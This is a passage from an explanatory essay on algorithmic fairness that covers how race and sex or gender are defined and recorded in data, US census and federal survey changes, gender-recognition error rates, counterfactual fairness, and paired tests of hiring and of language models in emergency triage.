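Hanna and colleagues argue that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, like height, when it is better understood as a relation between groups that institutions have created and maintained. On this account, being Black in the United States is a position in a hierarchy that laws, schools, courts and employers have shaped. Race is socially constructed in the sense that its categories could have been different, but they still have real effects on people's lives.

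Critics object that group fairness tests require a statistic to be equal across groups without regard to differences in the groups' social position. The formula for demographic parity is the same whether the groups are white and Black applicants or people born on odd and even dates. A tester can answer that the formula only measures a gap and that people must judge its importance, but a company that takes "equal rates" to mean "fair" has left out that judgement.

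Hanna and colleagues still support reporting a system's results by racial group, as long as researchers justify their categories, describe how they measured race and, if possible, use more than one measure. They also want researchers to consult the people most affected and to study racist practices before comparing rates. As an example, they cite a study by Rashida Richardson and colleagues of 13 US jurisdictions with predictive policing systems. In nine of them, the systems used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices, a problem that can be seen without comparing the systems' error rates by race.

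This advice gives testers better reasons for choosing one label over another, but it does not specify how large a gap is acceptable or which statistic to use. The relational view is also relevant to whether race can be a cause at all, which a later section discusses.

### Replacing racial labels with patterns of segregation

Benthall and Haynes think racial labels put designers in a dilemma. A system that ignores race will reproduce existing inequality, but one that uses racial labels reinforces categories that, in their view, have always served to rank people. They point out that even civil rights law adopted the categories that earlier governments had used for segregation.

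Their way out starts from segregation itself. Researchers commonly measure it with the dissimilarity index,

D = ½ × Σ |a_i/N_A − b_i/N_B|

where a_i and b_i are the numbers of people from groups A and B in area i, and N_A and N_B are the groups' totals. In the earlier postcode example, three-quarters of A and one-quarter of B live in the north, so D is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Half of either group would have to move to match the distribution of the other. But this formula needs to know who belongs to which group. Benthall and Haynes propose finding the groups from the data instead:

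1. Describe each person by features that influence how others classify them, such as appearance (perhaps taken from photographs), social class and national origin.
2. Add up these features for everyone in each neighbourhood, and put the totals on a common scale.
3. Find the combination of features that varies most between neighbourhoods, which statisticians call the first principal component.
4. Score each person on that combination and divide people into groups at a cutoff.
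5. Use these groups in place of racial labels in a fairness test.

A similar procedure could use networks of friends or contacts in place of neighbourhoods. The resulting groups would differ between countries and change as segregation changed. The procedure might also identify a segregated population that has no official category, just as people of Middle Eastern origin had none under the earlier US standards.

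Benthall and Haynes did not build or test the method, and they acknowledge that the groups it finds may not match recognisable races. For example, the features that vary most between neighbourhoods could mainly reflect income. The bank would then be comparing rich applicants with poor ones, and could miss discrimination against middle-class Black applicants. Collecting the data for the method is also more intrusive than asking applicants their race, particularly if the data includes photographs.

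Hanna and colleagues agree about the problem but reject the proposal to replace race with a race-like category. People still sort one another by race, so the replacement would not measure what causes the harm. A measure based on where people live may also suit housing better than criminal justice, education or employment. People would probably interpret the new groups as races anyway, as customers of DNA testing companies do with genetic ancestry despite geneticists' warnings.

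Choosing the features means judging what race consists of. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, argues that deciding what makes a variable racial is a moral and political question that technical methods cannot settle. Benthall and Haynes also recommend, more modestly, that anyone who stores a racial label should record who assigned it, when and in what circumstances, which avoids most of these problems. Such a record would have let later testers tell whether the COMPAS labels came from the defendants or from the police.

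### Whether governments should classify people by race

Some people object to any official racial classification. Governments invented many of the categories to decide whom to enslave, exclude or segregate, and asking citizens to classify themselves the same way may perpetuate those divisions. A person may not identify with any of the categories, or may think that her race is none of the state's business. Racial records can also be misused to harm people. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) examine the risks that collecting and using demographic data poses to individuals and communities, even when the aim is to make algorithms fairer.

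France has put this objection into practice. In 2007 its Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity may use objective data but may not classify people by race or ethnic origin. French researchers therefore often compare people by their own or their parents' country of birth. Using parents' birthplace can reveal discrimination against the children of Algerian immigrants, but it counts the grandchildren as part of the majority, even if employers still react to their names. Researchers can still send employers matched applications under different names, which requires no record of anyone's race.

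The US Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposes to remove the questions on race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. The Bureau argues that the constitutional purpose of the census is to divide seats in Congress among the states, which "should be colorblind" apart from an element of allegiance. It also says that a shorter form could encourage more people to respond. The constitutional argument is narrower than a general case against racial data, because race may be irrelevant to how many seats a state receives but still necessary for finding out whether a lender discriminates.

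Defenders of the questions accept that the categories are imperfect but think discrimination is harder to prove without them. For example, researchers found the bias in the hospital software described earlier only because they had patients' recorded race. The Population Association of America and Association of Population Centers (2026) told the Bureau that governments would lose their only comparable source of complete population data. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, said it depends on reliable census data to investigate complaints and win voting rights cases. These arguments support collecting racial data for particular purposes, and the government can accept them without treating its categories as natural or permanent.

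The proposal would not end federal data on race. Contreras reports that the Bureau could still ask about race in other surveys and obtain the data from government records. Civil rights advocates object that using records would let the government decide people's race, partly reversing the change made in 1960. The proposal does not specify whether records would replace people's own answers in 2030.

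Public comment closed on 2 November 2026 with 149,928 submissions, according to Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the changes. An analysis of the first 52,424 published comments found that 86% opposed the overall proposal, though commenters are not a representative sample. The Bureau must send Congress its list of topics by 1 April 2027. Legal challenges are expected, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). The decision will also affect companies that don't ask their customers about race, because the usual methods of estimating it from surnames and addresses rely on census data.

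## Sex and gender as categories in the data

A column for sex or gender looks simpler than one for race. It usually has two values, and most people would give the same answer however a form worded the question. For some people, though, the answer depends on the wording. Take a transgender man who has lived as a man for years but has never changed his passport:

| Dimension | What it refers to | His record |
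|---|---|---|
| Sex | Anatomy, chromosomes and hormones, usually judged from anatomy at birth | Female |
| Gender identity | A person's own sense of being a man, a woman or something else | Man |
| Gender expression | Clothes, hair, voice and manner | Masculine |
| Legal marker | The letter on a passport or other official document | F |
| Perceived gender | What other people take him to be | Man |

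Transgender people have a gender identity that differs from the sex on their original birth certificate, while cisgender people's identity matches it. Neither "man" nor "woman" fully describes non-binary people, who may or may not call themselves transgender. Sex can also be unclear, since people with intersex conditions have bodily traits that do not fit the usual criteria for male or female.

### What a typical column holds

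A form that asks people to tick "male" or "female" collects whichever dimension each person has in mind. A bank that copies the entry from a passport records the legal marker. Photo datasets mostly record perceived gender, because nobody asked the people pictured their gender. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) points out that most fairness research on computer vision reuses images that people never agreed to provide, so researchers have to guess gender from appearance.

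Whether a column is headed "sex" or "gender" is a poor guide to what it contains. In February 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told agencies that they could change "gender" to "sex" on a form without its approval if the options were already "male" and "female". Bouton and Redfield (2026), in *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections*, found many such changes, so a renamed column may well contain the same answers as before.

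Software increasingly guesses people's gender. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used three AI models to label 3 million pictures of people from a large web collection, then trained a classifier on the results. The labels cover perceived binary gender and leave out non-binary people. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) likewise tells the models it tests to choose "male" or "female".

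Adding a third gender category changes little when a model assigns gender from appearance. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) gave a model the option to label people in AI-generated images as "nonbinary", and the model used that label for 332 of 5,675,715 people, or about one in 17,000. The people in these images do not exist and have no gender identity, so the figure shows only how rarely the model classifies an appearance as nonbinary. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) added androgynous faces to a bias test and warned that the faces represent gender presentation, not identity.

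Xiang and colleagues instead asked people to report their own pronouns, in six categories. Their benchmark contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all of whom agreed to take part. Tests with the benchmark showed that models often associate long hair with "she", according to Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing*. Pronouns suit a test of such stereotypes, but they are less suitable for testing whether software that tracks body positions works equally well on male and female bodies, because they are only a proxy for sex.

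### What a binary column does to a test

A sex or gender column with only two values either leaves out non-binary people or puts them in a category that does not describe them. It also does not distinguish transgender people from others, so it can hide discrimination against them, even when all of them are refused. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants recorded as male and 1,000 recorded as female, and 10 in each group are transgender. If the bank refuses all 20 transgender applicants and approves half of the other applicants in each group, the selection rate is 49.5% (495 of 1,000) for both groups, and the impact ratio is exactly 1.

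As with race, the measured gap between men and women shrinks when the recorded label differs from what the decision-maker perceives, but usually only slightly. If the bank perceived 10 of the 1,000 recorded men as women and 10 of the 1,000 recorded women as men, a 12-point gap in selection rates would appear as 11.8 points. A tester comparing only men and women in the general population can often ignore the differences between sex, identity and perception, but a test of how transgender people are treated has to account for them.

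### How researchers defined automated gender recognition

The consequences are most direct when a system's only purpose is to predict gender. Automatic gender recognition classifies people by gender from photographs or video, usually using their faces. Its developers have proposed using it for advertising, counting customers and controlling access to toilets and changing rooms.

Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, examined how researchers in this field defined gender. The sample was 58 papers from seven leading journals and conferences in pattern recognition, published between 1995 and 2017. Keyes checked each for three assumptions:

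| Assumption | Papers that relied on it |
|---|---|
| Gender has only two categories | 55 of 58 (94.8%) |
| A person's gender cannot change | 42 of 58 (72.4%) |
| Gender can be read from the body | 35 of 58 (60.3%) |

Most papers outside these counts did not discuss the point. The first figure is the most reliable, because a paper's labels show how many categories it used. The second sometimes depends on indirect evidence. In one paper, the researchers suspected that a person labelled female in their data was "a man in a wig", without considering that the person might be transgender.

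Keyes also found 12 papers on human-computer interaction that used such software as a research tool, mostly to study social media. None mentioned transgender people or questioned the software's definition of gender. One did check the software's results against Twitter users' self-descriptions, such as "mother" or "husband", and the two matched for 82% of the women and 86% of the men. A later review, *From language to algorithm*, found transgender and non-binary people still largely absent from research on facial and gender recognition. It attributes this partly to shared datasets, which carry the same two categories from one project to the next.

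Keyes objects mainly to harms that error rates do not measure. Some papers propose cameras at toilet doors that alert staff when someone of the "wrong" gender enters. A transgender person could then face a demand for identification or a call to the police. A non-binary person could trigger the alert whichever toilet they used. A tester who compares error rates for men and women would count each alert as at most one error, the same as showing someone the wrong advertisement.

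### Error rates for transgender people

*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) measured how often four commercial services misclassify transgender people. It tested the services on 2,450 Instagram photos, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had used to describe themselves. The figures below are true positive rates, the share of each group that a service classified in line with the hashtag.

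| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |

The other three hashtags were #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary. All four services could return only "male" or "female", so the researchers set the services' accuracy on the 1,050 photos with these hashtags at 0%.

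A test that records gender only as male or female would miss almost all of this. If one man in 100 and one woman in 100 were transgender, average accuracy would be 97.3% for men and 98.2% for women. That gap is less than one percentage point, even though the services misclassified trans men about 12 times as often as people who used #man.

The hashtags are imperfect labels. Some people who posted under #man may be transgender, and some who used #transwoman may also be non-binary. People also choose which photos to post, so the rates may not apply to passport photos or security camera footage. These problems could shift the figures, but they are unlikely to explain the 27-point gap between #man and #transman.

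The software seems to respond to facial features, which are related to sex but can change. The College Fix's *Researchers find facial recognition software recognizes sex, not gender identity* gives a different interpretation, that the software correctly detects sex and that the researchers object to this. But software that detected sex would classify nearly all trans women as male, and these services classified 87% of them as female. *Facial Feminization Surgery*, a medical review, describes neural networks that misclassified about half of trans women's photos taken before the operation and classified 97% of those taken afterwards as female, although facial surgery does not change a person's chromosomes.

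AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains in its documentation that its male and female labels depend on how a face looks in a particular image and that customers should not use them to determine anyone's gender identity. It recommends using them for overall statistics, such as the percentage of a platform's users who are female. This use avoids labelling individuals, but the statistics still leave out non-binary users.

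More recent work adds little new data on these error rates. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) still relies on the 2019 figures. In *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives* (2026), Ferreira and Valença audited three services against 19 recommended practices, using the companies' documents instead of test photos. Google had removed gender labels from its image service. Amazon and the Chinese service Face++ still fell short, particularly in how they treat non-binary people and explain why they need to identify gender. Removing the label prevents this kind of misclassification, but a system can still treat people differently because of how they look.

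### The case for recording sex

The British government commissioned the sociologist Alice Sullivan to review how public bodies collect data on sex and gender. Her report, published in March 2025, found that many had replaced questions about sex with questions about gender, or had merged the two, and so had lost reliable data on sex. She recommended recording biological sex by default. She advised against using legal sex because people can change it with a certificate and the rules differ between countries.

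Part of the argument is medical, because sex affects which diseases a person can get and what counts as a normal test result. Sullivan criticised the National Health Service for letting patients change the gender marker on their records and giving them a new patient number. A trans man recorded as male may not receive an automatic invitation to cervical screening, although he may still need it. A model trained on such records could also miss patients who need screening.

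The other part concerns discrimination. Women have campaigned for decades against unequal pay, dismissal for pregnancy and medical research that studied mostly men. On this view, these disadvantages follow from being female, and measuring them over time requires a category whose meaning stays the same. Reclassifying a few people can also change the figures substantially when one sex is rare in the data. Suppose police record 1,000 people for an offence, of whom 20 are female. If they record five of the males as women, the apparent number of women rises by a quarter.

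### The case for recording gender identity

Supporters of recording gender identity argue that without it, nobody can measure discrimination against transgender people. A bank that refused all 20 of its transgender applicants could pass every comparison of males with females, whether its data recorded sex or gender identity. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that the ban on sex discrimination in employment also protects gay and transgender workers. Using statistics to show discrimination against transgender workers under that ruling requires knowing which workers are transgender.

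Medina makes this case in *LGBTQ Data at the Census Bureau*, written for the Movement Advancement Project, an advocacy organisation. She notes that in 2022 the Justice Department asked the Census Bureau to study adding such questions to its largest annual survey, partly to help enforce employment law. In a 2024 survey by the Center for American Progress, nearly a quarter of LGBTQI+ adults said they had experienced discrimination at work in the previous year. Researchers need employment data that include gender identity to test whether employers hire or pay transgender people at lower rates than others with similar qualifications, because self-reports like these cannot show it.

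Some also argue, out of respect, that people know their own gender and an institution should not overrule them. This argument is strongest for how an institution addresses someone and weaker for what a statistician should count, because a survey can record a person's sex without denying their identity.

Both sides can accept separate questions about sex and gender identity, and Sullivan recommended asking about gender identity separately where needed. They disagree more about what to record when a form has room for only one question. Sullivan's default is sex, whereas a 2022 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended collecting gender in most cases, and sex only where bodily traits are relevant.

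Whether a fairness test should use sex or gender identity depends on what the decision-maker reacts to. An employer who pays women less usually judges gender by name, voice and appearance, and may underpay a trans woman for the same reason. Perceived gender would be the most direct measure, but sex and gender identity are both good substitutes in a large workforce because they match it for most people. An employer who refuses to hire transgender people reacts to an actual or assumed mismatch between sex and gender identity, so neither column alone is enough to detect this discrimination.

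### Asking two questions

A two-question design records both sex and gender. The US National Inmate Survey, for example, asked prisoners which sex was on their original birth certificate, then whether they currently thought of themselves as male, female, transgender or none of these. A one-question design lists "transgender" or "non-binary" as options beside "male" and "female".

The two-question design finds people the single question misses. KFF's *Trump Administration Actions to Curb Data Collection* explains that some transgender people identify simply as male or female and would not choose "transgender" from a list. With two questions, a trans man who answers "female" and then "male" can still be identified. Staff at a Seattle sexual health clinic identified several times as many transgender and non-binary patients with two questions as they had with one. Bouton and Redfield trace the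 method to 1997, and the National Academies recommended it after reviewing two decades of tests.

The main weakness of using separate questions about sex at birth and current gender is that some people answer carelessly or misunderstand a question. Suppose 1% of 100,000 respondents are transgender and all answer correctly, while one in 200 of the cisgender respondents ticks the wrong box on one question. The survey would classify 1,495 people as transgender, but 495 of them, about a third, would be cisgender. In the National Crime Victimization Survey, interviewers reduced this problem by asking a follow-up question whenever the two answers differed.

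The wording of questions also affects the data. The 2021 census of England and Wales asked for people's sex, then whether the gender they identified with was the same as their sex registered at birth. About 262,000 people answered no. The Office for National Statistics later acknowledged that some people with limited English may have misunderstood the question, and in 2024 the figures lost their status as accredited official statistics. A clearer question could reduce such errors, but some people will still not want to tell a bank or a government that they are transgender.

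### The removal of US federal measures

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14168, which directs federal agencies to record sex only as male or female and to stop asking about gender identity. The order describes sex as an unchangeable biological fact and gender identity as a subjective feeling that cannot replace it. Its stated aim is to protect women's dignity and safety, which it says are at risk when institutions let men who identify as women into women's spaces.

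Bouton and Redfield of the Williams Institute, a UCLA research centre on LGBT law and policy, tracked what agencies did over the following year. About 360 federal data collections dropped at least one measure of sexual orientation or gender identity. Of these, 338 dropped gender identity, which 194 had measured with one question and 144 with two. The total includes questions that agencies had only planned or tested. Many of the collections were forms that few researchers would use to study discrimination, such as an application for a firearms licence, but 36 were national surveys.

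Agencies made 300 of the changes through a procedure for "non-substantive" revisions, which requires no public comment. The OMB advised that an agency could use it to delete a gender identity question if the form also had a question about sex, in effect treating the two as duplicates. Agencies also removed questions about sexual orientation from fifty collections, which the order did not require. The agency responsible for one of these, a survey of new doctorate recipients, explained that it had added the questions to comply with Biden-era orders that President Trump had since revoked.

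Several of the affected surveys are relevant to fairness in lending, health care and policing:

| Survey | What it dropped | What researchers can no longer compare |
|---|---|---|
| American Survey of Mortgage Borrowers | Gender identity and sexual orientation | Borrowers' experiences by either characteristic |
| Annual Business Survey | Gender identity and sexual orientation | Access to finance for LGBTQ-owned and other businesses |
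| National Health Interview Survey | Gender identity | Insurance and health of transgender and other adults |
| National Crime Victimization Survey | Gender identity and sex at birth | Rates of violence against transgender and other people |

The crime survey still has one relevant question, on whether victims think prejudice about gender identity was the motive. The Bureau of Justice Statistics paused it in March 2025, then restored it in May because federal hate crime law covers gender identity. Researchers can therefore estimate how many such crimes occur, but they cannot calculate how often transgender people are victims because the survey no longer records how many respondents are transgender.

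Researchers had barely begun to use some of the lost data. The Medicare survey added gender identity in 2023, and KFF found too few transgender respondents in the first year for a reliable estimate. Researchers sometimes combine several years of data to get a large enough sample, but they can no longer do that with this survey. KFF doubts that private surveys can fill the gap, because few are large enough to study such a small group.

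The changes have also made some data on sex less precise. The National Survey on Drug Use and Health used to ask which sex appeared on a person's original birth certificate. It now asks "Are you male or female?", and a trans woman could reasonably give either answer, which is the ambiguity Sullivan wanted to remove. Without a second question, researchers cannot tell how a trans respondent interpreted the first.

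Some tests do not require records of anyone's identity. In *Refusal as Silence*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave the AI model GPT-4V the same image and task but varied whether the prompt presented the user as male, female, non-binary or transgender. They report gendered disparities in the model's responses. The method works because the researchers could set the stated identity and hold everything else fixed, which a tester cannot do with a bank's past applicants.

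## Whether race or sex can be tested as a cause

Under the causal reading of group fairness, a bank must make the same decision about an applicant as it would have made if she had belonged to another group. Much else about her might also have been different in that case, so applying this reading requires a theory of how group membership affects everything the bank looks at.

### Counterfactual fairness

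Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this reading into a formal criterion. It relies on a structural causal model, which has three parts:

1. Background variables, which nothing else in the model causes and which usually nobody observes, such as a driver's temperament.
2. Observed variables, such as a person's group, income or choice of car.
3. An equation for each observed variable, which calculates its value from its direct causes.

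To intervene on a variable means to replace its equation with a fixed value and recalculate everything that depends on it.

Their main example is a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of group B prefer red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. With arrows pointing from cause to effect, the model looks like this:

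group → red car ← aggressive driving → accidents

Suppose a driver's liking for red cars equals her aggressiveness, plus 2 points if she belongs to B. A driver in B has a liking of 5. The tester works out what it would have been in A in three steps:

1. Infer the background variable from the evidence: her aggressiveness is 5 − 2 = 3.
2. Change her group to A.
3. Recalculate: her liking for red cars would have been 3.

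An insurer that sets premiums by this liking would have charged her less if she had belonged to A, so her premium is unfair. If the insurer subtracts 2 points for members of B, her premium depends only on her aggressiveness, not her group. The insurer therefore has to use the group label to treat her fairly, whereas fairness through unawareness excludes the label.

In symbols, let D be the decision, X the person's other features, and U the background variables. For someone in B, counterfactual fairness requires

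P(D_{G←A}(U) = d | X = x, G = B) = P(D_{G←B}(U) = d | X = x, G = B) for every decision d

where G←A means that the tester sets the group to A. The same must hold for people in A. Both sides of the equation describe the same person, who is actually in B.

A decision is always counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that group membership does not affect. But if employers' prejudice makes people in B more likely to lose their jobs and default, even a perfect prediction of default is counterfactually unfair, although a perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds.

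Kusner and colleagues tried the method on survey data from 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance test scores. They built one fair model on the assumption that an unobserved trait, "knowledge", affects all three and is unrelated to race or sex, and used only that trait to make predictions. The model's typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the data, including race and sex, and 0.894 for one that left out only those two. The loss of accuracy is small, but the predictions are fair only if the assumption about knowledge is right, and it is false if unequal schooling has left one group with less knowledge.

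Approving people who are likely to default may also not be in their interest. Silva (2024), who helped invent the criterion, discusses this objection in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He imagines a business owner who is less likely to succeed because the local community is prejudiced. Silva accepts that the risk is real, but replies that the owner might still succeed and that governments or charities could share the cost of failure. He would also let a bank use ordinary predictions to screen out extreme cases.

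### What no data can show

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that causal modeling adds little, because any algorithm that satisfies either counterfactual fairness or demographic parity also satisfies the other, or needs only a trivial change to do so. Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the simplest causal models, but shows that the reverse does not follow.

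A bank that approves the half of each group, A and B, with the highest incomes has equal selection rates. Its decisions are counterfactually fair only if each person it approves in B would also have been in the top half of A if she had belonged to A. That depends on how closely people's actual incomes correlate with the incomes they would have had in the other group. If the correlation is perfect, nobody's decision would change if they had belonged to the other group. If it is 0.5 and incomes follow a bell curve, a third of the people the bank approves in B would have been refused in A.

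Nobody can observe both incomes for the same person, so no data, even from an experiment, can reveal the correlation. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are generally impossible to test and call for treating causal models as provisional. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must first decide which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world.

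### Fair and unfair routes

Counterfactual fairness treats every effect of group membership as unfair, which can seem too strict. In the Berkeley admissions data, for example, women's lower admission rate came largely from their choice of department. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, regard the effect of sex through choice of department as fair, and only the direct effect of sex on admission as unfair. Their criterion requires that the decision would have been the same if the person's sex had been different along the unfair routes only. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out that this criterion becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness if every route counts as unfair.

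Chiappa and Gillam's method estimates how much of a variable's value comes through an unfair causal path, removes that part and keeps the rest. For example, a bank might add up points for income and savings and approve anyone with at least 92. An applicant in group B has 80 points. If she were in group A, she would have 10 more points for income, because employers underpay people in B, and 4 more for savings, because people in A tend to save more.

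| Routes the bank corrects for | Her points | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | Refuse |
| Income | 90 | Refuse |
| Income and savings | 94 | Approve |

The bank refuses her if it considers the difference in saving habits a legitimate basis for its decision, and approves her otherwise. The causal model separates the causal paths, but someone still has to judge which of them are fair.

### The objection from what race and sex are

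Some statisticians have long held that something can be a cause only if an experimenter could change it, and no experimenter can assign a person's race. Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise a different problem, which remains even if the change happens only in imagination. Their argument has four steps:

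1. A causal model represents sex as one variable and its supposed effects, such as choice of department, as other variables.
2. The model assumes modularity, meaning that one link can change while the other links, and the meaning of the variables, stay the same.
3. Many supposed effects of sex are part of what the category is. For example, people think of mathematics as a male subject, and expectations like this help to make "male" and "female" the social categories they are.
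4. Changing those links changes the category itself, so there is no separate "sex on its own" whose effect a tester could isolate.

They compare sex to religion. Going to Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, just as hydrogen atoms are part of a water molecule. They are not effects of being Catholic in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. One Catholic can stop going to Mass and still be a Catholic. But if all Catholics replaced Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it means now, and we would have no reason to expect being Catholic to have the same effects.

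The same point bears on why discrimination is wrong. Attached earlobes, like left-handedness, have no wider social meaning, so an admissions officer who rejects applicants for having them is irrational and unkind, but does not wrong those applicants in the way sex discrimination does. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that a model that separates sex from its social consequences leaves out what makes the direct effect of sex objectionable. Asking how Berkeley would have treated women if as many women as men had applied to study mathematics may reveal little about whether it treats them fairly now.

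Silva uses the phrase "old favorite zombie" to dismiss a related argument, that race cannot be a cause because no single intervention could change every aspect of it, but he does not discuss modularity there. A more direct answer to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann is that their third step must be defended separately for each feature. The step is plausible for the idea that mathematics is male, but less obvious for a particular applicant's savings. They also accept that one individual's features can change without changing the category. A tester can therefore ask what a particular employer would have done with the same file under a different name, although it is unclear whether the answer measures the effect of sex.

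### Perceived race as the cause

Many social scientists avoid the problem by treating the decision-maker's perception of race as the cause. When a prosecutor reads a suspect's file, for example, the effect of perceived race is the difference between what she would decide if she believed the suspect was Black and what she would decide if she believed the same suspect, with the same file, was white. Others treat signals of race, such as names, as the cause.

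Cases of mistaken perception support this approach. An employer who rejects an applicant because he wrongly thinks the applicant is Black acts for the same reason as an employer whose belief is correct. Singh and Wodak (2024) argue that the two cases need the same explanation, so the victim's actual race cannot be the best explanation of either.

*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) examines what perceiving someone's race involves. A prosecutor who perceives a suspect as Black may also assume that he is poor or has been in trouble before. Researchers usually adjust for income and criminal record to isolate the effect of race. But if beliefs about these things are part of perceiving someone as Black, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

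A researcher can defend adjusting for suspects' records by arguing that suspects with the same record deserve the same treatment. That is a moral claim about what counts as discrimination, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that researchers often present the adjustment as purely statistical. They don't rule out testing for discrimination, but they want researchers to state what they take race to be and what treatment they consider fair.

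### Race as a higher-level variable

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) accept that race is socially constructed but argue that it can still be a cause. They think the modularity problem arises because researchers put race and the features that constitute it at the same level of the same model.

Their analogy is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. One can say that it pecked at an object because the object was crimson, or because it was red. Both explanations are true, at different levels of detail. A mapping, which they call an alignment, assigns crimson and scarlet to "red", and cyan and turquoise to "blue". The simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one if two procedures always give the same result:

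1. Change the shade from crimson to cyan, see whether the bird pecks, and translate the result into the simpler model.
2. Translate the change first, into a change from red to blue, and see what the simpler model predicts.

An object's redness can cause a pigeon trained to peck at red objects to peck at it, even though nobody can change the object from red to blue while keeping it crimson. Likewise, race may be made up of lower-level features and social relations. It causes worse treatment if changing the features that make it up, and thereby the person's race, changes how others treat her. Requiring an exact match between the two levels is strict, and Mossé and colleagues allow approximate versions.

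The model leaves open which features belong to race, and so which ones a test should vary. Consider an employer who ignores names but marks down graduates of Howard, a historically Black university. The employer passes if the tester counts only the name as part of race, because changing an applicant's race then has no effect, but fails if the tester also counts attending Howard. The employer might insist that a university is a legitimate sign of ability, and the model cannot settle whether it is. Mossé and colleagues say that such choices need moral and empirical arguments, and that their framework only makes the choices explicit.

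Both sides want researchers to say what makes up a category such as race or sex, and which comparison reveals discrimination. They disagree about whether a causal model can then represent the answer.

### Changing the name on a CV

Paired tests are meant to detect discrimination without a full causal model. The tester makes two versions of an application that differ only in a signal of group membership, and compares the decisions. In the best-known example, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan randomly gave CVs names that sounded Black or white, such as Lakisha or Emily, and sent them to employers. According to Mossé and colleagues, CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, which corresponds to an impact ratio of 0.67 for those with Black-sounding names.

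Random assignment rules out the explanation that applicants with white names were better qualified. It does not show what employers inferred from a name, which can suggest social class as well as race. If employers reacted partly to class, a critic might say the study overstates the effect of race. Someone who thinks assumptions about poverty are part of how people see race would count that reaction as racial discrimination too.

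Better CVs also increased callbacks more for white names than for Black names. Employers may therefore have given the same qualification less weight under a Black name, which fits the claim that race and other features are hard to separate. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) rejects the whole model of discrimination as the effect of changing race in otherwise identical cases. But the finding that employers treated the same CV worse under a Black name does not depend on any theory of race. The theory matters for explaining the difference and deciding what else counts as discrimination.

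Auditors can run a similar test on screening software. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes scoring each candidate twice, the second time with protected attributes and their close proxies set to the values of the advantaged group. This requires access to the software but no causal model. Barach tested the method on census income records and the COMPAS data, not on CVs. Correcting the decisions it flagged raised the impact ratio substantially but not to equality, because features the audit treated as merit were also correlated with group membership.

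In a table, the auditor changes the entry for sex. A CV has no such entry, so the auditor must decide whether to change only the name or also the pronouns, any mention of a women's football team and the gap for maternity leave. Mossé and colleagues' model leaves this choice open.

### Changing one word in a medical case

Researchers have run many paired tests on language models, because they can change one word and leave the rest of the text identical. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) used 120 real emergency department cases. Four versions of each case described the patient as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and a fifth did not mention race. Language models rated the urgency of each version from 1 (most urgent) to 5 and made five other decisions, such as whether to order scans.

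The researchers first compared each model's independent answers to the Black and White versions, making 1,440 comparisons per model. The last column shows the changes in one direction minus those in the other.

| Model | Urgency differed | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Net shift towards Black version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 | 7.0% |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 | 4.8% |
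| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 | 6.1% |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 | 3.8% |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 | 2.6% |

The models' answers contain some randomness, so a few would differ even between identical texts. Random differences should be equally common in both directions, but the observed differences were not, so the net shift estimates the label's effect better than the total number of differences does.

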